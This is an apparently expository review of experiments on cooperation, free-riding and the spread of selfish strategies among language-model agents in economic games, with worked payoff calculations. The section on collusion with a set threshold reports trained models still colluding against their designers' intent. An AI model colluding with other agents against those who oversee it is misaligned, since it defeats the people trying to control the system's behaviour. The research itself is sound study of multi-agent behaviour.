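*When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Camerer and Fehr, 2006) argues more generally that a selfish minority sets the outcome when its behaviour gives the majority a reason to act selfishly too, and a prosocial minority does so when it gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. The order of moves can decide which happens. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players move at once, a conditional cooperator who expects defection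 will defect too. If one moves first and the other replies, a selfish first mover gets 3 by cooperating with a reciprocator, 0 by cooperating with a selfish player, and 1 by defecting against either. It therefore cooperates when more than a third of second movers reciprocate.

### Resilient cooperators

Cooperation faces a different threat when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so selfish players defect there. If they expect each other to do so, they also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this unravelling.

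Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied cooperation for longer than a usual laboratory session allows. Their 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. Cooperation unravelled at first, with the typical first defection coming earlier in the game over several days, but this stopped after about a week. About 40 per cent of participants were resilient cooperators, who avoided unravelling even at a significant cost to themselves. In the paper's learning model, a large enough minority of resilient cooperators permanently stops unravelling among a majority of rational players.

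A calculation with the payoffs above shows how a minority can do this. Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient, meaning they cooperate until their partner defects, and the selfish 60 per cent all plan to defect from the same round onwards. If that is the tenth round, a selfish player averages 29.6 by following the plan and 30 by defecting from the ninth. If the others defect from the ninth, defecting from the eighth still earns more than following the plan. Once the others defect from the eighth, however, a player who defects from the seventh earns 26, while one who waits until the tenth earns 26.6, because it cooperates for nine rounds with every resilient partner. The first defection therefore moves back and forth between the eighth and tenth rounds. If only 25 per cent are resilient, it moves as early as the sixth round before waiting earns more than defecting sooner.

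### One defecting model among five

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put language models from six developers into a public-goods game. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.32 to every member. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own total earnings. When five copies of one model played without exchanging messages, Claude agents still contributed something in every round, Grok agents did so in 16 per cent of cases, and Qwen agents never did.

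Seyedin and colleagues then mixed the models and let agents send public and private messages. The table's second column gives the cooperation rate, which the study defines as the share of decisions in which an agent contributed any amount.

| Group of five | Contributed something | Mean contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and one Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| One of each model except Qwen | 99.5% | 18.2 |
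| One of each except Gemini | 90% | 12.5 |
| One of each except DeepSeek | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| One of each except Grok | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| One of each except GPT-4o | 84% | 16.8 |
| One of each except Claude | 80.5% | 12.9 |

When grouped with four Claude agents, Qwen gave nearly everything throughout. In every group that included both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without an enforcer can restrain one defector but not two.

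The table supports a weaker claim. One agent that never contributes is enough to lower the share of non-zero contributions (the second column) to 80 per cent, so most of the other agents in the groups at 80 to 90 per cent must have kept giving something. The group without Grok had only one defector and still fell to 85.5 per cent, so what the other agents are like matters as well as the number of defectors. Each row rests on only two runs, or 200 decisions, and 99.5 per cent means that one decision was to give nothing.

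Grok's label as a defector comes from the games without messages. When agents could talk, a group of five Grok agents contributed 19 tokens on average, while five Qwen agents contributed 5.7. Grok's contributions also declined only modestly in the group without Qwen. It therefore behaves more like a conditional cooperator that stops giving when a free-rider is present, so one free-rider can lead to a second. Qwen's behaviour was also conditional. It gave little in groups with other Qwen agents and nearly everything in groups with Claude agents that kept contributing.

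When agents elected a manager who could fine and reward members, all six mixed groups contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. But model family is only a rough proxy for behavioural type. All the agents had the same selfish instruction, so their differences came from training, and a new version of the same model may behave differently.

### Societies with 0, 40 and 100 per cent resilient cooperators

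In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model different instructions, so that differences between agent types would not be differences between model families. In each society of five, every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Resilient agents had instructions to cooperate by default, to punish defection only briefly and not to defect near the end. The other agents had no such instructions. All agents saw records of earlier games, but the records were anonymous, so no agent could build a reputation.

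Jung and colleagues compared societies with none, two and five resilient agents, using five small open-weight models. The table shows the change in each type's cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Unprompted agents, with two resilient agents rather than none | Resilient agents, in the mixed society rather than among their own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | +14.2 | −3.5 |
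| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo 3 (reasoning) | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (instruction-tuned) | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 (instruction-tuned) | −8.9 | −23.5 |

The resilient agents cooperated less in mixed groups in every model, and Gemma's also first defected about six rounds sooner. The resilient agents' prompt allowed brief retaliation, so they were less steadfast than the word "resilient" suggests. The unprompted agents clearly cooperated more in only two models. In Llama and Gemma, adding cooperators made the unprompted agents cooperate less, the opposite of what the human experiment would suggest. Llama also reciprocated poorly in a separate test, cooperating more often after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

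The study tested only three mixtures, so it cannot locate a critical share. That would require returns across all mixtures, as in simulations of large groups. The types were also easy to shift, at least in Qwen. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding agents that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated more and defected later, while Llama changed little.

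### Reasoning models as free-riders

Qwen's written reasoning shows why that reminder helped. In one game it used a fixed probability p that its partner would cooperate, calculated expected payoffs of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected. That is correct for a single round, but over repeated rounds, defecting makes the partner less likely to cooperate later.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025) found similar behaviour in a public-goods game with seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. They counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

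By that measure, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent, while four conventional models never did. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that, without sanctions, giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode less often, at 30 per cent of the time on its highest reasoning setting, 7 per cent on its lowest and never on the middle one. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting come from single runs, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

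The o1-preview agents were identical, yet they gave at least 15 tokens in 44 per cent of cases and at most 5 in 51 per cent. Because identical agents can act so differently, the number of free-riders in such a group shows how agents acted rather than what type they are.

### Altruistic, mixed and selfish societies sharing a resource

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated societies of language-model agents that began as all altruists, all selfish agents or half of each. The agents fished from a common stock, ate a fixed amount each round, could punish one another and voted on a shared rule. An altruist began with a norm such as preserving the lake for future generations, and a selfish agent with one such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier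 if the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

When the fish stock regrew slowly, societies of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started altruistic, while societies of the smaller models collapsed early however they started. When the stock regrew three times as fast, the smaller models often lasted longer if they started selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. Since one death ends a run, excessive restraint can shorten survival time just as overfishing can.

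The choice of model affected survival time more than the share of altruistic agents did. In the rich environment, the model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time and the altruistic share for 2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting norms, while DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit. In the poor environment, the altruistic share had no consistent effect across models.

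Giving agents a starting norm also does not reliably fix their types. Agents revised their norms as they saw how others fared and which rule the group adopted, so a society that began half selfish may not have stayed that way for long.

### Collusion with a set threshold

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the designers want to prevent cooperation within the group. Eight agents each decide whether to collude, and collusion succeeds only if at least t of them do. Success multiplies each colluder's capital by 1.2, failure multiplies it by 0.8, and an agent that abstains keeps what it has. After each of three rounds, every agent sees what the others did and earned.

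The game is a stag hunt in which colluding takes the place of hunting the stag. An agent gains on average by colluding if the chance that enough others join is above one half. If each of the other seven colludes independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed 9 per cent when t, the total number of colluders needed, is 2, 36 per cent when it is 4, 64 per cent when it is 6 and 91 per cent when it is 8.

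In the experiments with a Qwen3 model, collusion grew over the rounds when t was 2 or 4 and declined, often to almost nothing, when t was 6 or 8. Han and colleagues had also trained versions of the model not to collude. At t = 4, training on pairs of good and bad answers lowered the collusion rate from 76.8 to 57.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 35.7 per cent, but collusion then rose again in both versions.

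The lowest of these rates is just under the 36 per cent at which colluding becomes worthwhile, so a group of eight has little protection. If agents choose independently at that rate, about three groups in ten will have at least four colluders, and the others then see that colluding worked. In one group trained by reinforcement learning, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The rates are consistent with 56 decisions each, which would be one group of eight in each of the study's seven scenarios, so a few agents could have changed them noticeably.

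Han and colleagues also had eight agents bargain over a number that some were assigned to raise and the others to lower. Agents abandoned their assigned side most often when the split was seven to one, and less often when it was closer to even, such as five to three. A lone dissenter, like the single Qwen among Claude agents, tended to give way to the majority, unlike the committed minorities that can overturn a convention.

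### Whether the agents adapt at all

The results so far don't show whether groups kept cooperating because their agents responded to one another or because those agents would have contributed anyway. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a collective-risk game. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120, or 20 each, when p is above one half.

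Human groups playing under the same rules had reached the target in half of their games when the risk p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. Four of the five language models tested contributed about 20 units each at every positive risk, and four of the five contributed even when p was zero and there was no loss to prevent. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

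The models responded to their partners, though often in an unhelpful way. With five partners scripted never to contribute, a model could not reach the target, yet no model chose to give nothing from the start. Qwen3-235B gave about 30 units, more than usual, which is the reverse of conditional cooperation. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less when its partners gave more, cutting its total to 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents that contributed more than they needed to.

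One agent could still make a group fail. Six Gemini agents always reached the target by giving exactly 20 each. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at 118, short of the target. A group of Claude agents made up for the same shortfall by giving slightly more than their share.

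With the pool at 118, Qwen did not pay the last 2 units, though a selfish learner that understood the game would have. Paying would have left it 20 units for certain, whereas not paying left it 22 only if no catastrophe came. Not paying lowers its expected earnings whenever the risk of catastrophe is above one eleventh, and Huynh and colleagues ran the mixed games at risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, all above that level.

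Some of the scripted partners copied the other members' average contribution from the previous round, rounded to the nearest allowed amount. If all six members are giving 2 and one stops, the average each copier uses falls to 1.6, which rounds back to 2, so the copiers keep giving. They would also keep giving with two free-riders, but three would lower the average to 0.8, and the copiers would all stop in the next round. When players can give only fixed amounts, copying causes a sudden collapse at a tipping point, here half the group, instead of a slow decline.

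### From a group to a population

Selfish agents may invade more easily when groups keep cooperating despite one free-rider than when one free-rider ends cooperation. Suppose a large population forms random groups of five with the payoffs that Seyedin and colleagues used. Five contributors earn 32 each per round. If one member stops contributing and the other four continue, the free-rider earns 45.6 and the others earn 25.6 each. If a second free-rider ends all contributions, everyone earns 20.

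Selfish agents then spread from any small share, because most of them are the only free-rider in their group. The population settles at a selfish share of 38 per cent, where their advantage disappears. By then, 62 per cent of groups have at least two free-riders, and average earnings have fallen from 32 to 23.8. If a single free-rider were enough to end contributions at once, it would earn 20 while agents in groups of contributors earned 32, so selfish agents could not invade.

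Conditional cooperators fall between these cases because they withdraw gradually. If the four others copy the average as described above, a lone free-rider earns more than members of fully cooperative groups in games of up to seven rounds, and less in longer games. Copying can therefore protect cooperation in the population even though it ruins it within a group, provided that groups stay together long enough. A free-rider whose companions persuade it to contribute, as the Claude agents apparently persuaded Qwen, earns about as much as they do, so it has no advantage that would help it spread.

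None of these experiments let higher earners become more common, but Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents imitated them. Within any one game, whoever contributes less earns more than its companions unless a catastrophe is certain. So in a population of six that forms a single group, imitation favoured Qwen, which gave less than its companions. In a population of 30 with random groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents also competed with members of groups that had reached the target. At low risk, it favoured Qwen in both populations.

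## Language-model strategies spreading by imitation

Huynh and colleagues calculated how imitation would change a population of up to 30 language-model agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the process with 512 agents. Each simulated user runs an assistant built on one of three language models and tells it to favour either the user or the group. Users then copy others whose assistants earn more, so each type of assistant spreads or declines according to its material payoff. The small-group experiments did not allow this.

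### From an instruction to a program

Willis and colleagues ask a language model for a strategy once, because asking it for every move of hundreds of agents would be slow and expensive. The model reads the rules and describes a strategy in plain words. In a second request, the same model turns that description into a Python program that takes the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A user can read and test the program before relying on it. Willis and colleagues replaced programs that did not run but kept those with poor logic, because they also wanted to measure bad reasoning.

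Prompts for the Collective attitude asked for an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and prompts for the Selfish attitude asked for an individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at a low reasoning setting, each wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games, for a total of 9,216 across the three models.

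The attitude serves as a type here because it sets the program's aim without fixing its moves. A Selfish program reacts to what happens in a game but never revises its own rules, so it is not a selfish learner.

To see how the models interpreted the instructions, Willis and colleagues ran every program against all 5,461 possible histories of three opponents over up to seven rounds. In the public-goods game, the Collective programs written by Claude, GPT and Gemini cooperated in 68, 67 and 39 per cent of cases, respectively, and the Selfish programs in 8, 9 and 14 per cent. In the resource game, however, the prompt word "collective" led all three models to write programs that behaved more like the Selfish ones than like those from the other three Collective words.

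### The three games

Every game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, the n players choose at the same time, and afterwards each learns only how many others cooperated.

The public-goods game is the linear one described earlier, with the pot doubled. If c of the n players contribute, each player earns 2c/n, plus 1 if it kept its unit.

In the collective-risk game, everyone earns 2 in a round if at least half the group contributes, and nothing from the pool otherwise. A player who does not contribute keeps 1. Unlike Huynh and colleagues' version, this game involves no chance, and each round is scored separately.

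In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that starts at its capacity, K = 4n. If the stock is S, a restrained player takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes twice as much. The stock R that remains after the harvest then grows to

R + 2R(1 − R/K)

but never beyond K. If everyone holds back, the harvest halves a full stock, regrowth restores it, and each player earns 2 a round. If everyone harvests intensively, each earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If a share x of the group always holds back, setting the new stock equal to the old one shows that it settles at a fraction (3x − 2)/x² of capacity. The stock therefore dwindles towards nothing if no more than two thirds of the group hold back.

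Willis and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0 per cent for the lowest total a group can earn to 100 per cent for the highest. In the public-goods game, welfare is the share of cooperative moves. In the collective-risk game, a group earns the least when it falls one contributor short of the number needed, because its contributors have wasted their units. A group in which nobody contributes therefore scores above zero, at 14 per cent with four players and 24 per cent with 64.

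### Welfare in every mixture

Willis and colleagues then measured the welfare of groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 at every possible mix of one model's Collective and Selfish programs, drawing 200 random groups for each mix.

In the public-goods game, welfare collapsed in groups of Claude's and GPT's programs when the Selfish share rose to about 60 per cent. Groups of GPT's Selfish programs contributed almost nothing. Gemini's groups kept good welfare even when every program was Selfish, mainly because its Selfish programs were far more likely to contribute in the first round.

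The programs' contribution thresholds explain why welfare can fall so steeply. Willis and colleagues print the most typical program for each model and attitude in this game. GPT's typical Collective program contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Its typical Selfish program keeps its unit for two rounds, then contributes if at least half of the others did so in both, and always defects in the last round. In a group of 64 with 32 of each, the Collective programs sustain contributions, the Selfish ones join from the third round, and 92.5 per cent of all moves are cooperative. With 31 Collective programs and 33 Selfish ones, first-round contributions fall one short of half, no one contributes after that, and 2.4 per cent of moves are cooperative. A model's 512 programs have different thresholds, so measured welfare falls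 less abruptly and at a somewhat lower Collective share.

Results differed in the collective-risk game because the group needs only half its members to contribute. Welfare was highest near an even split. Claude's groups did well with about 40 per cent Collective programs, while GPT's needed about 45 per cent and Gemini's about 50. With a larger Collective share, groups contributed more than they needed to.

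All three models did worse as Selfish-majority groups grew. Chance accounts for much of this, because small groups are more likely than large ones to reach half by chance when the average player contributes too little. If each player contributes with probability 0.4, at least half the players contribute in 52 per cent of rounds in a group of four, about 7 per cent in a group of 64, and fewer than one in a thousand in a group of 256.

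In the common-pool game, Gemini's programs preserved the stock in groups of four, whatever the mix of Collective and Selfish programs. In groups of 64, even an all-Collective group reached only 50 per cent of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's Collective programs did well at every group size, but their Selfish-majority groups did worse as the groups grew.

### Imitation among 512 users

These curves show the group's return at each mix but not which attitude would spread. To study spread, Willis and colleagues put all three models in one population. Each user has a "genotype", which is one of six combinations of model and attitude, and runs one program drawn from the set for that combination.

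In every generation, users play four games in random groups. Their total payoff is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the worst and best totals any single player could get. Each user i picks another user j at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff of j − payoff of i)))

This is the rule used earlier for populations of reciprocators. The constant β sets the strength of selection and is 1 in the main simulations. A user who compares payoffs with an equally successful user switches half the time. If the other user's payoff is higher by 0.1, the probability of switching is 52.5 per cent, and even the largest possible gap raises it only to 73 per cent. Imitation is noisy, but small advantages accumulate over generations, so if Selfish users lead by 0.1 on average, the ratio of Selfish to Collective users grows by about 5 per cent per generation.

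After imitation, each user's model has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random, and so does their attitude. These random changes alter the attitude of about one user per generation and prevent any type from disappearing for good. Users copy only the model and the attitude, because programs are usually hidden from other people. Anyone whose model or attitude has changed draws a new program. Each simulation runs for 2,000 generations, and the results below are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations.

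| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users dominate every game and welfare is very low. Welfare in the collective-risk game is 23 per cent, slightly below what a group would score if nobody ever contributed. GPT's Selfish programs make up 65 per cent of the population in the public-goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game.

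In groups of four, attitudes predict behaviour poorly. The public-goods groups cooperated in 65 per cent of moves, although only 40 per cent of users were Collective. Even if the Collective programs always contributed, the Selfish ones must have contributed in at least 40 per cent of their moves.

### Why small groups help

As in the one-shot game, a contributor loses less in a smaller group, since each unit contributed returns 0.5 to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A single program can also influence the others more in a smaller group. The table shows how much this matters by giving the earnings of the two typical GPT programs over 20 rounds of the public-goods game in a group of four.

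| Collective programs among the three companions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a Collective program | 19.5 | 37 | 38.5 | 40 |
| Earnings of a Selfish program | 20 | 20.5 | 40 | 41.5 |

The Selfish program does slightly better except when the player's own choice decides whether the group cooperates at all. In that case the Collective program gains 16.5. In a large population with random groups of four, Selfish programs can invade a Collective population, but their share settles at about 18 per cent. Collective programs can return to a Selfish population once they exceed about 1 per cent of it.

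In groups of 64, a player decides the outcome only if exactly 31 of the other 63 players are Collective, which happens in at most one game in ten. Selfish programs therefore earn more at nearly every mix, except in a narrow range around 46 per cent Collective, where the two earn almost the same. This calculation covers only two of the 3,072 programs written for the game, and in groups of four, Collective users did worse in the full simulation than in the calculation.

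In the common-pool game, an intensive harvester bears more of the damage it does to the stock when the group is small. If one player in a group of four always harvests intensively while the others hold back, it earns 46 over the game, compared with 40 for each member of a fully restrained group. If a second player also always harvests intensively, each of the two earns about 12.5. In a group of 64, a lone intensive harvester earns 79 because it hardly affects the stock.

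Willis and colleagues offer group selection as another explanation. When groups are small, some consist entirely of Collective users by chance. If those groups earn enough, Collective users can spread even though most of them do worse than the Selfish users in mixed groups. In the paper's appendix, raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out luck in who is grouped together, left the results almost unchanged. Small groups must therefore help through average payoffs rather than occasional good luck. The appendix also varies β, and the results for groups of four further qualify the explanation.

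| Game | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: Collective users (welfare) | 53% (71%) | 40% (65%) | 18% (49%) |
| Collective risk: Collective users (welfare) | 26% (67%) | 18% (57%) | 24% (56%) |
| Common pool: Collective users (welfare) | 61% (83%) | 56% (91%) | 12% (94%) |

Without selection, random changes would keep the two attitudes equally common on average. Stronger selection lowered the share of Collective users in the public-goods and common-pool games, but it should have raised their share if group selection favoured them. Much of their presence in those games at β = 1 is due to weak selection. Their share withstood stronger selection only in the collective-risk game, which suggests that the two attitudes stably coexist there.

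In the common-pool game, welfare rose as Collective users disappeared. At β = 4, Gemini's Selfish programs took over, making up 87 per cent of the population, but cooperation survived. Groups of four earned 94 per cent of the possible welfare, compared with the 95 per cent they would have earned if everyone had always shown restraint.

In groups of 64, random changes of attitude can explain why a few Collective users remain. In the public-goods game, an advantage of about 0.04 on the payoff scale for Selfish users would be enough to hold the Collective share at 11 per cent. A program loses roughly that much by contributing alone in two or three of the 20 rounds. The Collective share fell to 4 per cent at β = 4 and rose to 23 per cent at β = 0.25, as expected if selection keeps removing Collective users and mutation keeps replacing them.

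Group size and population size have different effects. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six, and at moderate and high risk the smallest contributor lost its advantage as soon as the population reached seven or eight. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512, and Selfish users did better in larger groups. Both patterns make sense, because a free-rider does well when it competes mainly with the group members it exploits, or when its group is so large that its defection hardly matters. Selection strength also differed greatly between the two studies. Both set β to 1, but Huynh and colleagues applied it to raw payoffs, so a lead of 5 units out of 40 made copying 99 per cent likely.

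### How over-cooperation invites selfish entrants

In the collective-risk game, a group of four earns 8 in total per round if everyone contributes, 9 if three contribute, and 10 if two contribute. If only one contributes, the total falls to 3.

Selfish entrants therefore do no harm at first. Each one that replaces a surplus contributor keeps its own unit, and the pool still reaches its target. Willis and colleagues point out that Collective programs tend not to defect, so Selfish ones get this gain, which gives users a reason to switch to them.

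However, the entrants have no reason to stop at half. Suppose that players in random groups either always contribute or never do. Contributing costs 1 and brings 2 if it is decisive, so, as in the dam example, it is worthwhile only if it is decisive often enough, here more than half the time. The probability of being decisive is at most 44 per cent in groups of four and 10 per cent in groups of 64, so non-contributors earn more whatever the mix of the two strategies.

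With groups of 64, the population's average earnings rise from 2 a round when everyone contributes to about 2.35 when 36 per cent are selfish. They then drop to about 0.73 when 60 per cent are selfish, below the 1 that everybody would earn if nobody contributed. Observers who tracked only average earnings would see them improve until shortly before the collapse.

### Aggressive and cooperative strategies in pairs

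Willis, Du and colleagues had language models write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), the study on which this work builds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of three prompting styles. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used the previous section's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0.

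The populations had 12 players, and everyone played everyone else. At each step, one player was chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaced a random player. The process ended when only one attitude remained. There was no mutation, so an attitude that died out could not return.

This study did vary the starting shares. With GPT-4o and the plainest prompt, a population that started with four players of each of the three attitudes became entirely aggressive in 14 per cent of 100 runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected from chance alone. A population that started with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind did so in 66 per cent, compared with 67 per cent from chance alone.

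The payoffs explain why the second figure matches chance. Cooperative players earned 3.00 a round against each other, while an aggressive player earned only 2.09 against a cooperative one, so cooperative players resist invasion. But a cooperative player earned 1.55 against an aggressive one, while two aggressive players earned 1.81 each, so a few cooperative players cannot spread back through an aggressive population. By formula, the selection threshold is an aggressive share of 78 per cent in a large population. It is lower in a population of 12 because no player meets itself. With eight aggressive players, all three attitudes earn 1.94, so the experimenters happened to start this population exactly at its threshold.

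Aggressive strategies spread less under other prompts. When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive ones cooperated more and earned more, but cooperative ones did better against every kind of partner. Aggressive strategies still took over in 49 per cent of runs that began with an aggressive majority, because chance often outweighs a modest disadvantage in a population of 12. Claude's aggressive strategies were weaker. With the plainest prompt, they took over in 4 per cent of runs that began with an even split and 36 per cent of those that began with an aggressive majority.

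When each move had a 10 per cent chance of error, aggressive players took over more often in most settings. With GPT-4o's rewritten strategies, their share of wins rose from 19 to 28 per cent in runs with an even start, and from 49 to 63 per cent in runs with an aggressive start. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognise. But errors also narrowed the payoff differences between attitudes, and both new figures are close to what chance alone would give.

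GPT-4o's aggressive players usually earned more than their opponents but less than they would have earned by cooperating. A selfish player, maximizing only its own payoff, would often have behaved like the cooperative players instead.

The two studies' results are compatible, since a pair is the smallest group and a program in a pair can respond directly to its partner's defection. Group size may also explain a disagreement about newer models. In the first version of the 2026 paper, Willis and colleagues reported that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The latest version compares only three recent models and makes no such claim. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models kept a cooperative bias in populations of 12 playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma.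 That study does not establish whether population size or the selection rule explains the difference.

### Strategies passed down the generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies models that rewrite the strategies they inherit. Twelve agents play a donor game in which one player gives up part of its resources and its partner receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, but a donor sees what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continues for ten generations.

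In five runs per model, average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. When donors could also spend resources to reduce a recipient's, societies of Claude agents did somewhat better, while Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

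Claude's five runs also diverged. Agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their resources in the first generation of the two runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes hypothesise that a society whose initial cooperation is below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. The evidence is thin, because the two failed runs would have had the two lowest starting averages one time in ten even if initial generosity made no difference. Any such threshold would be in how much agents give, not in the share of selfish agents, because all 12 agents had the same model and goal.

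Cooperation in Claude's societies may have risen because new agents made the strategies they read more generous, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to rewrite strategies in one direction, cooperation can rise or fall regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves and suggest testing new strategies against a fixed population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes the same weakness and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment. Willis and colleagues' simulations avoid the problem because mutation switches models and attitudes at random.

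### What the simulation assumes

Willis and colleagues name binary actions, fixed strategies and anonymity as the main simplifications in their 2026 study, and each probably affects the result. With only two actions, a program cannot contribute slightly less as a warning, so if it cuts its contribution in response to low cooperation, it must defect fully.

Fixed strategies could make cooperation look either more or less fragile than it would be among learners. In a group made up only of GPT's typical Selfish program, each player earns 20 over the game when 40 was possible, because the program defects permanently after two rounds of low contributions. A selfish learner might discover that contributing early can raise its earnings. It might also learn to exploit Claude's typical Collective program, which contributes a quarter of the time even when nobody else does.

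Anonymity removes the reputations that sustain cooperation in many of the populations described earlier. Vallinder and Hughes's agents used reputations, and when the record was cut from three steps to one, cooperation increased less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. Random grouping is another assumption. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on who was connected to whom.

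The simulated users also care only about payoff. Real users may be loyal to a brand, find switching inconvenient or object to what a Selfish assistant does. Loyalty and inconvenience would mostly slow imitation, much as a lower β does. Large groups still ended with low welfare at β = 0.25. Moral objections could change the direction of imitation, because users who keep a Collective assistant even when it lowers their payoff would act like the committed minorities that can overturn a convention.

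The simulations show where populations end up but do not locate a selection threshold. In groups of four playing the public-goods game, the standard error of the Collective share across 100 runs is 1 percentage point, so individual runs typically ended within about 10 points of the average. If some had become almost entirely Collective and others almost entirely Selfish, the standard error would have been nearer 5. All the runs therefore seem to have ended with similar mixes of strategies. Willis and colleagues did not vary the starting mix as the 2025 study had, so a second stable outcome could still exist beyond a threshold that no run crossed.

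The programs are public and take little compute to run, so anyone could look for such a threshold by recording the payoff to each attitude at each population mix, or by running the simulation without mutation from several starting shares of selfish programs.
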